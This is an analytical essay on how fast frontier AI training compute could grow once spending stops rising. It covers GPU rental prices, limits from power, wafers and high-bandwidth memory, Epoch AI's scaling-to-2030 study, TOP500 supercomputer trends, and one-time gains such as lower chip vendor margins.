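The average H100 rent on the trading platform Ornn rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Rents for old chips would normally fall as better ones arrive, but companies that couldn't get enough newer chips were turning to old ones. Some customers renewed long-term leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, Kress said on Nvidia's November earnings call, covered in Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

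Advertised prices can exaggerate these increases. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But newer chips remained expensive, with the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

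When prices rise, spending can grow without adding any compute. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 400 million H100-hours at 35% utilization. The price increase from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour would add roughly $235 million to its cost.

The research firm TrendForce expects capex at nine large cloud companies to rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If all that money bought hardware and price-performance improved 1.49x, the companies would get 3.1 times as much new compute as the year before. If the same hardware also became 20% more expensive, they would get 2.6 times as much.

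These price increases aren't a good guide to the residual rate, because they come largely from demand growing faster than supply. If spending stopped rising, the shortage would ease and prices would probably fall. Compute could then grow faster than the residual rate for a year or two. Until then, higher prices bring developers closer to their budget limits.

If spending stays flat for several years, 1.4x a year is a reasonable central estimate for growth in compute per dollar. A rate of 1.5x would require the recent pace to continue, while 1.2x is plausible if transistor density improves more slowly and chip designers find few new gains.

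| Growth per year | Years per tenfold gain | Gain over ten years | What it would correspond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 12.6 | 6x | Density grows 1.15x and manufacturing adds 1.05x, with no design gains |
| 1.3x | 8.8 | 14x | The trend for all GPUs from 2006 to 2021 |
| 1.4x | 6.8 | 29x | The trend for Nvidia's data-center GPUs since 2007 |
| 1.5x | 5.7 | 58x | The trend in AI chip purchases from 2023 to 2025 |

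## Limits on money, power and chips

The residual rate of about 1.4x a year assumes that budgets stop growing while electricity and chips remain available. If power or chip production stops growing first, developers have to get more computing speed from each watt or each square millimeter of silicon, and each of those measures improves at its own rate.

| What stops growing | What still raises compute | Growth per year |
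|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Speed per dollar | 1.3x to 1.5x |
| Electric power | Speed per watt | 1.3x to 1.4x |
| Output of advanced chips | Speed per unit of silicon | 1.2x to 1.35x |

These rates apply to a developer that builds each new training system with the same amount of money, power or silicon as the last one. If chip output stayed flat, the world's total compute could grow faster than this for a while, because new chips would add to the old ones. Under a power limit, new chips would have to replace old ones.

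### Speed per watt

The most efficient AI chips have gained about 40% in speed per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave a figure of roughly 40%, but also gave a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since efficiency growing 40% a year would double in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years takes growth of only 29% a year.

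Some evidence supports the lower figure. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) reports that the energy efficiency of GPUs used for training improved 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did in 2020, which works out to 1.32x a year.

Compute per watt has recently grown faster at the largest data centers. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year, so compute per watt has grown about 1.43x a year. These figures cover only about two years, and much of the gain probably came from the switch to Blackwell chips.

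If the energy efficiency of AI chips improves 1.4x a year, fixed power and a fixed budget allow the same growth in compute. Epoch AI notes that the watts needed per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat because energy efficiency and compute per dollar have improved at similar rates. If efficiency improves 1.28x a year, a flat budget would buy chips that need about 9% more power each year, so power would limit growth more than money would.

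A developer that runs short of power can also replace inefficient chips with more efficient ones. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw about 946 megawatts, while the equipment at New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, can draw 1,037 megawatts. Yet Colossus 2 has roughly twice as much computing capacity.

### Speed per unit of silicon

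Speed per chip has grown 1.36x a year in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Rahman in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Speed per unit of silicon may have grown more slowly, since some of that gain may come from larger chips. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* gave a figure of 1.35x a year for speed per square millimeter, which is almost as high as the per-chip rate and so may be a little generous. Forecasts for the coming decades are lower, at 1.2x to 1.25x a year.

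Memory could be a tighter limit than silicon. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory placed beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and the newer B300 has 288, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The B300 is about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so speed per gigabyte rose only about 22%. If HBM production stopped growing, designers could put less memory on each chip, but the chips would then spend more time waiting for data.

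### Packaging, memory, then wafers

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores the data. Advanced packaging joins the two with very dense wiring. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the logic dies for leading AI chips and does most of the packaging, using a process called CoWoS. Three companies make the HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

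Packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. They could outbid phone and PC makers for more logic dies, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory.

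A high share of HBM or CoWoS packaging doesn't prove a shortage by itself, since manufacturers produce both almost entirely for AI. Part of the rise in the four companies' HBM share also came from US export controls, which cut off Chinese buyers. The stronger evidence of a memory shortage is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI, and that major customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

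The scarcest input for making AI chips has changed about once a year. Packaging was scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage eased as TSMC added capacity. Memory became scarcer during 2025, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027.

Logic chips became a bottleneck too in 2026. All the main families of AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process (N3) at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC's yearly capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, and the company now lacks the cleanroom space to add machines quickly. Chiam and colleagues expect N3 supply to fall short of demand for about two years. CoWoS packaging is less of a problem, partly because TSMC has no reason to build packaging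 lines for wafers it can't produce.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving 25% of the N3 wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips. That is useful but not transformative, since Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The extra chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation.

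The supply of all three inputs has been growing, at very different rates:

| Input | Growth |
|---|---|
| TSMC's CoWoS capacity | About 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025 |
| HBM, by value | About 1.9x in 2025 |
| TSMC's total wafer capacity | 1.08x a year from 2014 to 2023 |

Spending and power can't keep growing at this pace once wafers are scarce. Nvidia's supply of CoWoS wafers is already growing more slowly. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* quotes Morgan Stanley figures of 53,000 wafers in 2023 and 200,000 in 2024, with 425,000 expected in 2025 and 595,000 in 2026. Annual growth falls from 3.8x to 2.1x and then 1.4x.

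Wafer capacity can grow faster than it did before the boom. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that total wafer capacity might grow 27% a year if TSMC increased its capital spending by 50% a year, but it forecast growth of only 5% to 20% a year for leading-edge wafers.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

If chips are the limit, it makes sense to start from chip production, as romeo did:

training compute = speed per unit of silicon × silicon produced for AI × share used in one run × training time

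With training time fixed, romeo's growth rates were:

| Factor | Next three years (from 2025) | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of silicon | 1.35x | 1.2x |
| AI chip production | 1.65x | 1.3x |
| Share of chips used in one run | 1.5x | 1.0x |
| Training compute | about 3.4x | 1.56x |

AI chip production could grow 1.65x a year because AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity, so chip designers could take wafers from other products as fast as packaging and memory allowed. Once they have taken most of those wafers, production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, which romeo put at roughly 1.2x to 1.4x a year. The share of chips used in a single training run must also stop growing eventually.

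The first of these changes has come early. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will use most of TSMC's N3 production in 2026, although phones and PCs still use a large part of its older 5-nanometer production.

The spending and supply calculations describe the same chips, so they should give the same answer. Suppose the cost of a training system per unit of silicon changes by a factor *p* each year. Then:

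- growth in spending = growth in silicon × *p*
- growth in speed per dollar = growth in speed per unit of silicon ÷ *p*

Multiplying the two cancels out *p*. The calculations agree for the current boom. Nesov's 2.35x for spending and 1.42x for price-performance multiply to 3.3x, as do romeo's three factors before rounding. Together, the two calculations imply that the cost per unit of silicon is falling about 5% a year (1.35 ÷ 1.42 = 0.95).

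The agreement at 1.55x after 2028 is harder to defend. It requires speed per dollar to grow 1.4x a year while speed per unit of silicon grows only 1.2x, so the cost per unit of silicon would have to fall about 14% a year (1.2 ÷ 1.4 = 0.86), or 93% from 2028 to 2045.

Lower profit margins could account for only part of this decline in the cost per unit of silicon. Nesov estimates that chip designers' margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would cover about six years of a 14% annual decline. After that, manufacturing or the rest of the data center would have to keep getting cheaper. If the cost per unit of silicon stayed flat instead, a 1.2x gain in speed per unit would be only a 1.2x gain per dollar. Spending would then have to grow 1.3x a year, not 1.1x, to buy romeo's chips.

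Nesov also doubts that global chip supply is much help in predicting the size of one company's largest system, as long as that company uses a small part of the total. This objection was fair in 2025, but it will weaken if the leading developers keep increasing their share of the world's compute.

### The 2024 study of scaling through 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow:

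| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that, with all the limits combined, training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which was enough to stay on trend. In its projections, power limits training runs first, followed by chips. It mostly set aside whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars for the hardware.

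**Power.** Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. However, Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

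**Chips.** In the median forecast, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents in a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The forecast assumed that GPU production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that the largest run could use about a quarter of the world's stock.

**Data.** The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the indexed web had about 500 trillion. Using 30 times as much text on a model 30 times as large would take 900 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could raise this limit. Text generated by AI models, which Epoch AI left out, might raise it much further.

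Latency limits how much training fits into nine months, because some steps have to happen in order however many chips a developer owns. Each layer of a model needs eight matrix multiplications, one after another, for every batch of data, and each multiplication takes at least 14 millionths of a second on linked GPUs. Larger models have more layers and need more data, which adds steps, and larger batches bring little benefit beyond a certain size.

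Epoch AI's forecast that single sites would reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 now looks cautious, since New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. The record for site power would then double about every 16 months, more slowly than the recent rate of every ten months, although companies may announce larger sites before then.

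Total power has also grown faster than expected. The study started from about 3 gigawatts of AI data centers in North America at the end of 2023 and projected roughly 30 gigawatts in the United States by 2030. By the end of 2025, AI data centers worldwide already had about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If half of that was in the United States, the country already had half the power projected for 2030. The comparison is rough, because the newer figure is inferred from chip sales and includes cooling. The study may also have underestimated how fast efficiency improves. If it improves 1.4x a year instead of 1.28x, the run that needed 6 gigawatts would need about 3.

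The study correctly predicted that packaging and memory would be the first constraints on chip supply, but wafers became a constraint sooner than it expected. Its main forecast assumed that data-center GPUs would take about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030. It considered a takeover of TSMC's newest production lines plausible but left it out of that forecast. AI's share of TSMC's N3 process is already about three times the assumed 20%, though the two figures differ in scope. The 20% covers other processes besides N3, and the newer estimate also counts processors and networking chips.

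Even so, the world should have enough chips for the on-trend run. Epoch AI estimated that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, out of a world stock of about 100 million. Cumulative sales had reached 20 million by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5x a year, which would add about 33 million in 2026. If annual sales then stayed flat, the stock would still pass 100 million in 2028. Gathering 20 million for one run may be harder than producing them, since even the planned New Mexico site would have only about 5 million.

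Nobody has publicly tested the other two ceilings. Grok 4 used about 1/120 of the compute at the low end of the data range. Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again argued that growth could continue to 2030, and named investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

### Five years under each limit

We can compare the three limits using New Carlisle, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and costs $35 billion. Running for 3.5 months at 40% of peak speed, a system of this size could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose its owner builds a replacement five years later, and the limit on either money, power or chips has stayed the same throughout.

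| What stays fixed | Yearly growth | Size after five years (H100-equivalents) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, slower progress | 1.2x | 1.7 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Power, slower progress | 1.28x | 2.4 million | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Silicon, recent progress | 1.35x | 3.1 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Power, recent progress | 1.4x | 3.8 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Budget of $35 billion | 1.4x | 3.8 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
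| Nothing (recent trend continues) | 3.3x | 270 million | 10³⁰ |

The result changes by a factor of about two depending on which limit applies, and by a factor of 70 or more depending on whether any limit applies. If the power record kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, the system in the last row would need about 70 gigawatts, more than twice what all the world's AI data centers had at the end of 2025.

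A complete halt in chip production growth is the least likely of these cases because TSMC is already expanding. If the silicon available for each new system grew 1.3x a year and speed per unit grew 1.2x, as romeo suggested, the replacement system would have 6.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than a flat budget would buy if compute per dollar grew 1.4x a year, so money would be the limit.

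The fixed-budget case also depends on power and chip supply. If speed per watt grows 1.28x a year, the new system needs 1.7 gigawatts. If speed per unit of silicon grows 1.2x a year, the new system needs more than twice as much silicon as the old one. If suppliers can't provide that much silicon at the old price, $35 billion buys fewer than 3.8 million H100-equivalents.

### How a shortage becomes a higher price

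Suppose developers double their spending in a year when suppliers can deliver only 1.56 times as much new computing power as the year before. If all the money goes to those chips, the price per unit of computing power has to rise 28%. Price-performance falls 22%, even though the chips have improved. If a developer reaches its spending limit at these prices, the underlying cause is a shortage of chips, although the developer will appear to have run out of money.

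Part of the recent growth in spending on AI chips has gone to higher memory prices. The four largest US AI chip designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Some of that paid for more memory per chip, and some for higher prices. Ordinary memory has since become so expensive that manufacturers can earn at least as much from it as from HBM. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect that AI chip designers will have to pay more to get manufacturers to expand HBM production.

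Developers can also get around a power shortage by paying more to build their own power plants. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants with carbon capture would cost up to $6,000 for each $30,000 H100, adding 20% to the hardware cost. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030 because it assumed that chips would get cheaper faster than they got more energy-efficient. A 40% surcharge cancels one year of price-performance gains if those gains are 1.4x per year. Developers can afford that, provided they can get the equipment and permits. Spending more does less to shorten the wait for grid connections, which averaged about five years in the United States.

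Chip shortages can ease in a similar way, as when customers finance a memory factory that adds supply later. But if developers stopped increasing their budgets, TSMC and the memory makers would have less reason to expand, and chips would be in short supply if spending growth later resumed.

The supply of wafers and memory is currently a tighter limit on growth in frontier compute than money. Compute rents would fall if developers ran out of money while suppliers kept expanding, but rents rose in 2026. In August of that year, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

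## What happened to the growth of supercomputers

Supercomputers are the closest precedent for large computing systems built on slowly growing budgets. Governments paid for most of the largest ones. The speed of the fastest machine almost doubled every year until 2013, but has since grown only about 1.4x a year, close to the rate that the forecast predicts for AI training compute after spending stops rising.

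This suggests an argument by analogy for AI. When budgets grow slowly, the largest machines can grow little faster than hardware improves. AI budgets will eventually grow slowly too, so growth in training compute will fall to the rate of hardware improvement. But supercomputer budgets were already growing slowly while speeds were doubling, which weakens the analogy.

Most of the evidence comes from the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since June 1993. Operators run a program called Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations, and submit the speed their machine reaches. Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, so its results aren't directly comparable with the speeds of AI systems in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

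### Growth before and after 2013

| | June 1993 (FLOP/s) | June 2013 (FLOP/s) | June 2026 (FLOP/s) | Growth per year, 1993–2013 | Growth per year, 2013–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.94x | 1.38x |
| All 500 machines | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.84x | 1.41x |

The 1993 speeds come from *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking* (Strohmaier, 2021), a talk by one of the list's founders. The combined speed for 2013 comes from TOP500's *Highlights* (2014), and the latest speeds come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Strohmaier, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, estimated that the combined speed grew about 80% a year before June 2013 and 40% a year after that. A thousandfold increase used to take 11 years, but it takes 20 at 1.41x a year.

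Growth slowed at different times in different parts of the list. The speed of the 500th machine fell below its trend in June 2008, and the combined speed did so in June 2013, according to The Next Platform. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) places the break in the second half of 2013. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) puts the growth in the 500th machine's speed at 1.91x a year until 2008 and 1.55x a year after that. Since June 2014, its speed has grown only 1.28x a year.

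A break in the trend is harder to date for the fastest machine, because a new record-holder appears only every few years. Its speed grew 1.98x a year between November 2008 and November 2013, slightly faster than before. Benhari and colleagues find that it grew 4.24-fold in the four years to November 2018 (1.44x a year) and 7.68-fold in the next four (1.67x a year). It has only doubled since. According to HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024), Strohmaier said not to expect a machine that reaches 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the speed of the first exascale systems, by 2030. If the record speed grows 1.38x a year from its current level, it would reach 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in early 2031.

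Growth in the combined speed has picked up, from an average of 1.37x a year in the decade to June 2023 to 1.53x a year over the next three years. The total in June 2023 was 5.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to *An overview of the late 2024 supercomputing landscape in 6 charts* (Buntz, 2024). LineShine, a Chinese machine that joined the list at number one in June 2026, accounts for part of the faster growth. Without it, the recent rate is 1.47x a year.

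### Number of processors, purchase cost and power

Strohmaier and colleagues split the growth into increases in the number of processors per machine and in the speed of each processor. They used only newly listed machines and left out those with GPUs or other special processors.

| | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per machine | 1.29x a year | 1.07x a year |
| Speed per processor | 1.45x a year | 1.45x a year |
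| Product | 1.87x a year | 1.55x a year |

On this evidence, processors kept improving at the same rate, and growth slowed because machines stopped getting much bigger. This supports the analogy less well than it appears to, given what the machines cost.

ASCI Red cost $72 million in 1997 and Roadrunner $140 million in 2008, both in 2023 dollars, according to The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*. The US Department of Energy later spent about 20% more than planned on El Capitan, which became the fastest machine in 2024. If the planned cost was $500 million, the midpoint of the range in The Next Platform's *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too*, El Capitan cost about $600 million.

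| Growth per year | ASCI Red to Roadrunner (1997–2008) | Roadrunner to El Capitan (2008–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack speed | 1.84x | 1.58x |
| Purchase cost | 1.06x | 1.10x |
| Speed per dollar | 1.73x | 1.45x |

Costs rose slowly in both periods, and slightly faster in the second, but growth in speed per dollar fell. This comparison uses only three machines, and their prices are uncertain. Jaguar, which was about as fast as Roadrunner, cost $215 million in the same year. Using Jaguar's price instead would put cost growth at 1.10x before 2008 and 1.07x after, but growth in speed per dollar would still fall, from about 1.67x to 1.49x.

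The two breakdowns are compatible if processors were getting cheaper before 2008. With budgets growing 1.06x a year and processor counts growing 1.29x, the cost per processor would have fallen about 18% a year. One likely reason is that clusters of mass-produced processors replaced custom-built machines. After 2008, the cost per processor would have risen slightly. The comparison is rough because the processor counts cover many ordinary machines, while the prices cover only a few flagships. Still, anyone tracking only the speed of each processor in 2008 would have missed the slowdown.

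The change in machine size is clearer in power data. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) reports that the largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts for China's Tianhe-2. Tianhe-2 took first place in 2013, so the record grew about 1.44x a year. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, so growth since then has been only 1.07x a year. The remaining growth in the fastest machine's speed, 1.29x a year, came from more computation per watt.

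According to Feldman, a supercomputing center that outgrows its building's electricity supply has to build a new facility, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere. The Department of Energy capped its first exascale machines at 40 megawatts, so power, as well as money, limited their size.

The years from 2014 to 2018 came closest to a fixed limit on machine size. Benhari and colleagues find that the five fastest machines used almost constant power in those years, while their combined speed grew 1.47x a year. Power then doubled by 2022, but speed grew only slightly faster, at 1.51x a year, so annual growth in speed per watt fell from about 1.47x to about 1.27x. A four-year average can therefore be a poor guide to the next four years, even if machine size barely changed during the years it covers.

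### Dennard scaling and delayed purchases

Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. While it held, chipmakers could shrink transistors and raise a processor's clock speed without increasing its power use. The rule broke down between about 2005 and 2007, when leaking current began to overheat the chips. Chipmakers then added more cores (separate computing units on one chip), which raised the chip's total speed but helped only programs that could divide their work among the cores.

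In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues attributed the slowdown mostly to slower growth in the number of processors. By 2019, according to The Next Platform, Strohmaier attributed it to the end of Dennard scaling. Companies own many of the slower machines on the list, and they reacted first. When a new system no longer offered enough extra speed for the money, they postponed the purchase or bought a smaller one.

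Government laboratories had steadier budgets and could save for longer. Suppose a laboratory sets aside $40 million a year and replaces its machine every four years, so each machine costs $160 million. If it waits five years instead, it can spend $200 million and get a machine 25% larger. This sustains growth for a while, but the laboratory must wait longer each time to repeat the gain. Strohmaier thinks this is why growth in the combined speed, which depends mostly on the largest machines, held up for five more years. GPUs and other accelerators probably helped as well.

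Replacement did become less frequent. Between 2008 and 2013, the average age of a listed machine doubled from 7.6 months to more than 15. Each list used to include about 190 new machines out of 500, but the average fell to 48 over the two years covered by *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* (2025). The November 2026 list had 27, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). Slow replacement lowers the list's combined speed because old machines stay on it, but it can't by itself explain why the record-holders' speed grew more slowly.

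The recession that began in 2007 is a weaker explanation for the slowdown. Some observers suspected it at first, but growth stayed slow long after the economy recovered.

### Machines missing from the list

Operators submit machines to the TOP500 list voluntarily, and some of the largest machines are absent. Before LineShine appeared in 2026, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several exascale-class systems it had not submitted. Most of the large cloud companies' systems are missing too. In *Exponential Technologies* (2025), Simon, another founder of the list, says the lack of data on these companies and their AI data centers is a problem for measuring progress.

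Chinese machines missing from the list probably don't explain the slowdown. Chinese machines took first place in 2013 and still held it in 2017, well after growth had slowed. Unlisted machines could affect the later growth rate, but only a little. If an unlisted government machine were twice as fast as LineShine, growth since 2013 would be 1.45x a year instead of 1.38x.

The AI systems missing from the TOP500 matter more. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), El Capitan had only 22% of the computing performance of xAI's Colossus in March 2025. So the TOP500 shows a slowdown among machines built mainly for science, while companies kept building larger ones for AI.

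### AI supercomputers since 2019

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated growth among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. Their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few missing systems could change the results.

| Growth per year | Fastest TOP500 machine, 2013–2026 | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 |
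|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.38x | 2.5x |
| Power | 1.07x | 2.0x |
| Speed per watt | 1.29x | 1.34x |

The Linpack and AI supercomputer speeds use different number formats, and Linpack measures achieved speed while the AI figures are theoretical peaks. Even so, speed per watt improved at almost the same rate in both groups. AI supercomputers grew faster mainly because their owners built much larger systems. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year.

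The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year while their hardware costs grew 1.9x a year, so speed per dollar grew about 1.32x a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 70% of the growth in speed, compared with only 10% to 20% for the government flagships. A spending plateau would therefore slow the growth of AI supercomputers far more than it would have slowed that of the government flagships.

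Summit, the leading system in 2019, cost about $200 million. Colossus cost about $7 billion in March 2025, or 35 times as much, and was more than 50 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore rose much less than it would have at 1.32x a year. Pilz and colleagues note that public buyers often get larger discounts, so comparing a government machine with a company's can understate progress in hardware.

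Pilz and colleagues also compare their 2.5x with growth of 1.45x a year for the fastest TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023. The 1.45x figure is too low, because the list's speeds for 1993 and 2023 imply about 1.75x a year. The long-run average also does not show that growth slowed after 2013. AI supercomputers have grown somewhat faster than the fastest TOP500 machine did before 2013, and much faster than it has since.

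Comparing public and private AI supercomputers is a better test of the role of budgets, since both groups could buy similar chips in the same years. The leading company systems grew 2.7x a year and the leading public ones 1.9x. The more obvious cause of the gap is the number of chips each group could afford, though differences in chip choice may explain some of it. Public growth was still well above the hardware rate, partly because public budgets also rose. For example, El Capitan cost about three times as much as Summit.

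### Public budgets and commercial revenue

The main difference between supercomputers and frontier AI is who pays. Government supercomputers don't generate revenue to fund their successors, and officials often fix their budgets years in advance. The budgets for Summit and its sister machine Sierra stayed the same for four years while memory and GPU prices rose. AI companies can raise investment and use revenue from one system to help pay for the next, so we can't infer much from slow growth in public budgets about when AI budgets will level off.

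The prospect of AI use has already changed what governments can build. The Next Platform guesses that Solstice and Discovery, two machines planned by the Department of Energy, will cost $6 billion and $4 billion respectively. The department's science office had a total budget of $8.24 billion in fiscal 2025. The department calls the projects public-private partnerships, and The Next Platform expects it to rent part of the machines' capacity instead of buying them.

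Commercial money isn't always more dependable, though. Companies were the first buyers to cut back after 2008, because they cared most about what each dollar bought. If AI hardware improved more slowly, some AI companies might also delay purchases, although strong demand for their services could keep them buying.

The supercomputer data support a broad range of estimates for how fast compute would grow after spending stops rising. Speed per dollar grew about 1.45x a year between Roadrunner and El Capitan, but that period includes the fast years before 2013. Since then, the fastest machine's speed has grown 1.38x a year. If budgets have risen about 10% a year over the same period, speed per dollar has grown only 1.26x a year. AI chips may do better because they have also gained from shorter number formats. El Capitan reaches 16.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a test that allows mixed formats, more than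 nine times its 64-bit speed.

The supercomputer data can't show how a plateau in AI spending would affect chip research. In June 2026, 91% of TOP500 machines used processors from Intel or AMD, which also sell to the much larger markets for PCs and ordinary servers. Sales in those markets funded better chips whether or not supercomputer budgets grew. Nvidia depends far more on AI spending than Intel and AMD do on supercomputer spending.

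## One-time gains that could cushion a plateau

AI developers could keep training compute growing for a while on flat budgets, much as government laboratories did by buying supercomputers less often. They could get chips more cheaply, use number formats with fewer bits, train for longer, or use more of their existing compute for the final training run. Each of these would raise training compute once without changing its later growth rate.

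### Converting gains into years

Suppose training compute grows at the residual rate of 1.4x a year and a developer finds a one-time gain of *G*. From then on, its compute is *G* times what it would have been, and it reaches any given level sooner by

years gained = ln *G* ÷ ln 1.4

A one-time 2.5-fold gain equals about 2.7 years of growth at 40% a year (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.4). With that gain, the second 2,000-fold increase in *Slowdown After 2028* would take about 20 years instead of nearly 23.

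| One-time gain | At 1.3x a year | At 1.4x a year | At 1.5x a year | At the recent 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 year | 3 months |
| 2x | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 2.5x | 3.5 years | 2.7 years | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| 5x | 6.1 years | 4.8 years | 4.0 years | 12 months |
| 10x | 8.8 years | 6.8 years | 5.7 years | 17 months |

A gain that looks minor today, when it saves a few months, would be worth years in a plateau.

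### Vendor margins and in-house chips

Nvidia sells its chips for about four times what they cost to produce, so a fixed budget would buy more of them if Nvidia's margins fell. Nesov bases an upper limit for this gain on an H100 system that costs about $49,000 per chip, including $33,800 for the server. Even if 90% of the server's price were profit, removing that profit would save only about $30,000, or roughly 60% of the system's cost. The same budget would then buy about 2.5 times as many systems.

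The real gain is probably much smaller. In a later comment, Nesov cites a cost of about $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data center, of which $22 billion goes to Nvidia, and puts Nvidia's margin at about 25% of the total. Removing that margin would give a gain of 1.33x, worth less than a year. A 75% margin on $22 billion would be a third of the total, so removing it would give a gain of 1.5x, worth 1.2 years. But Nvidia won't sell at cost. If its gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, its chips would cost half as much, the data center would cost $39 billion, and the gain would be 1.28x, worth about nine months.

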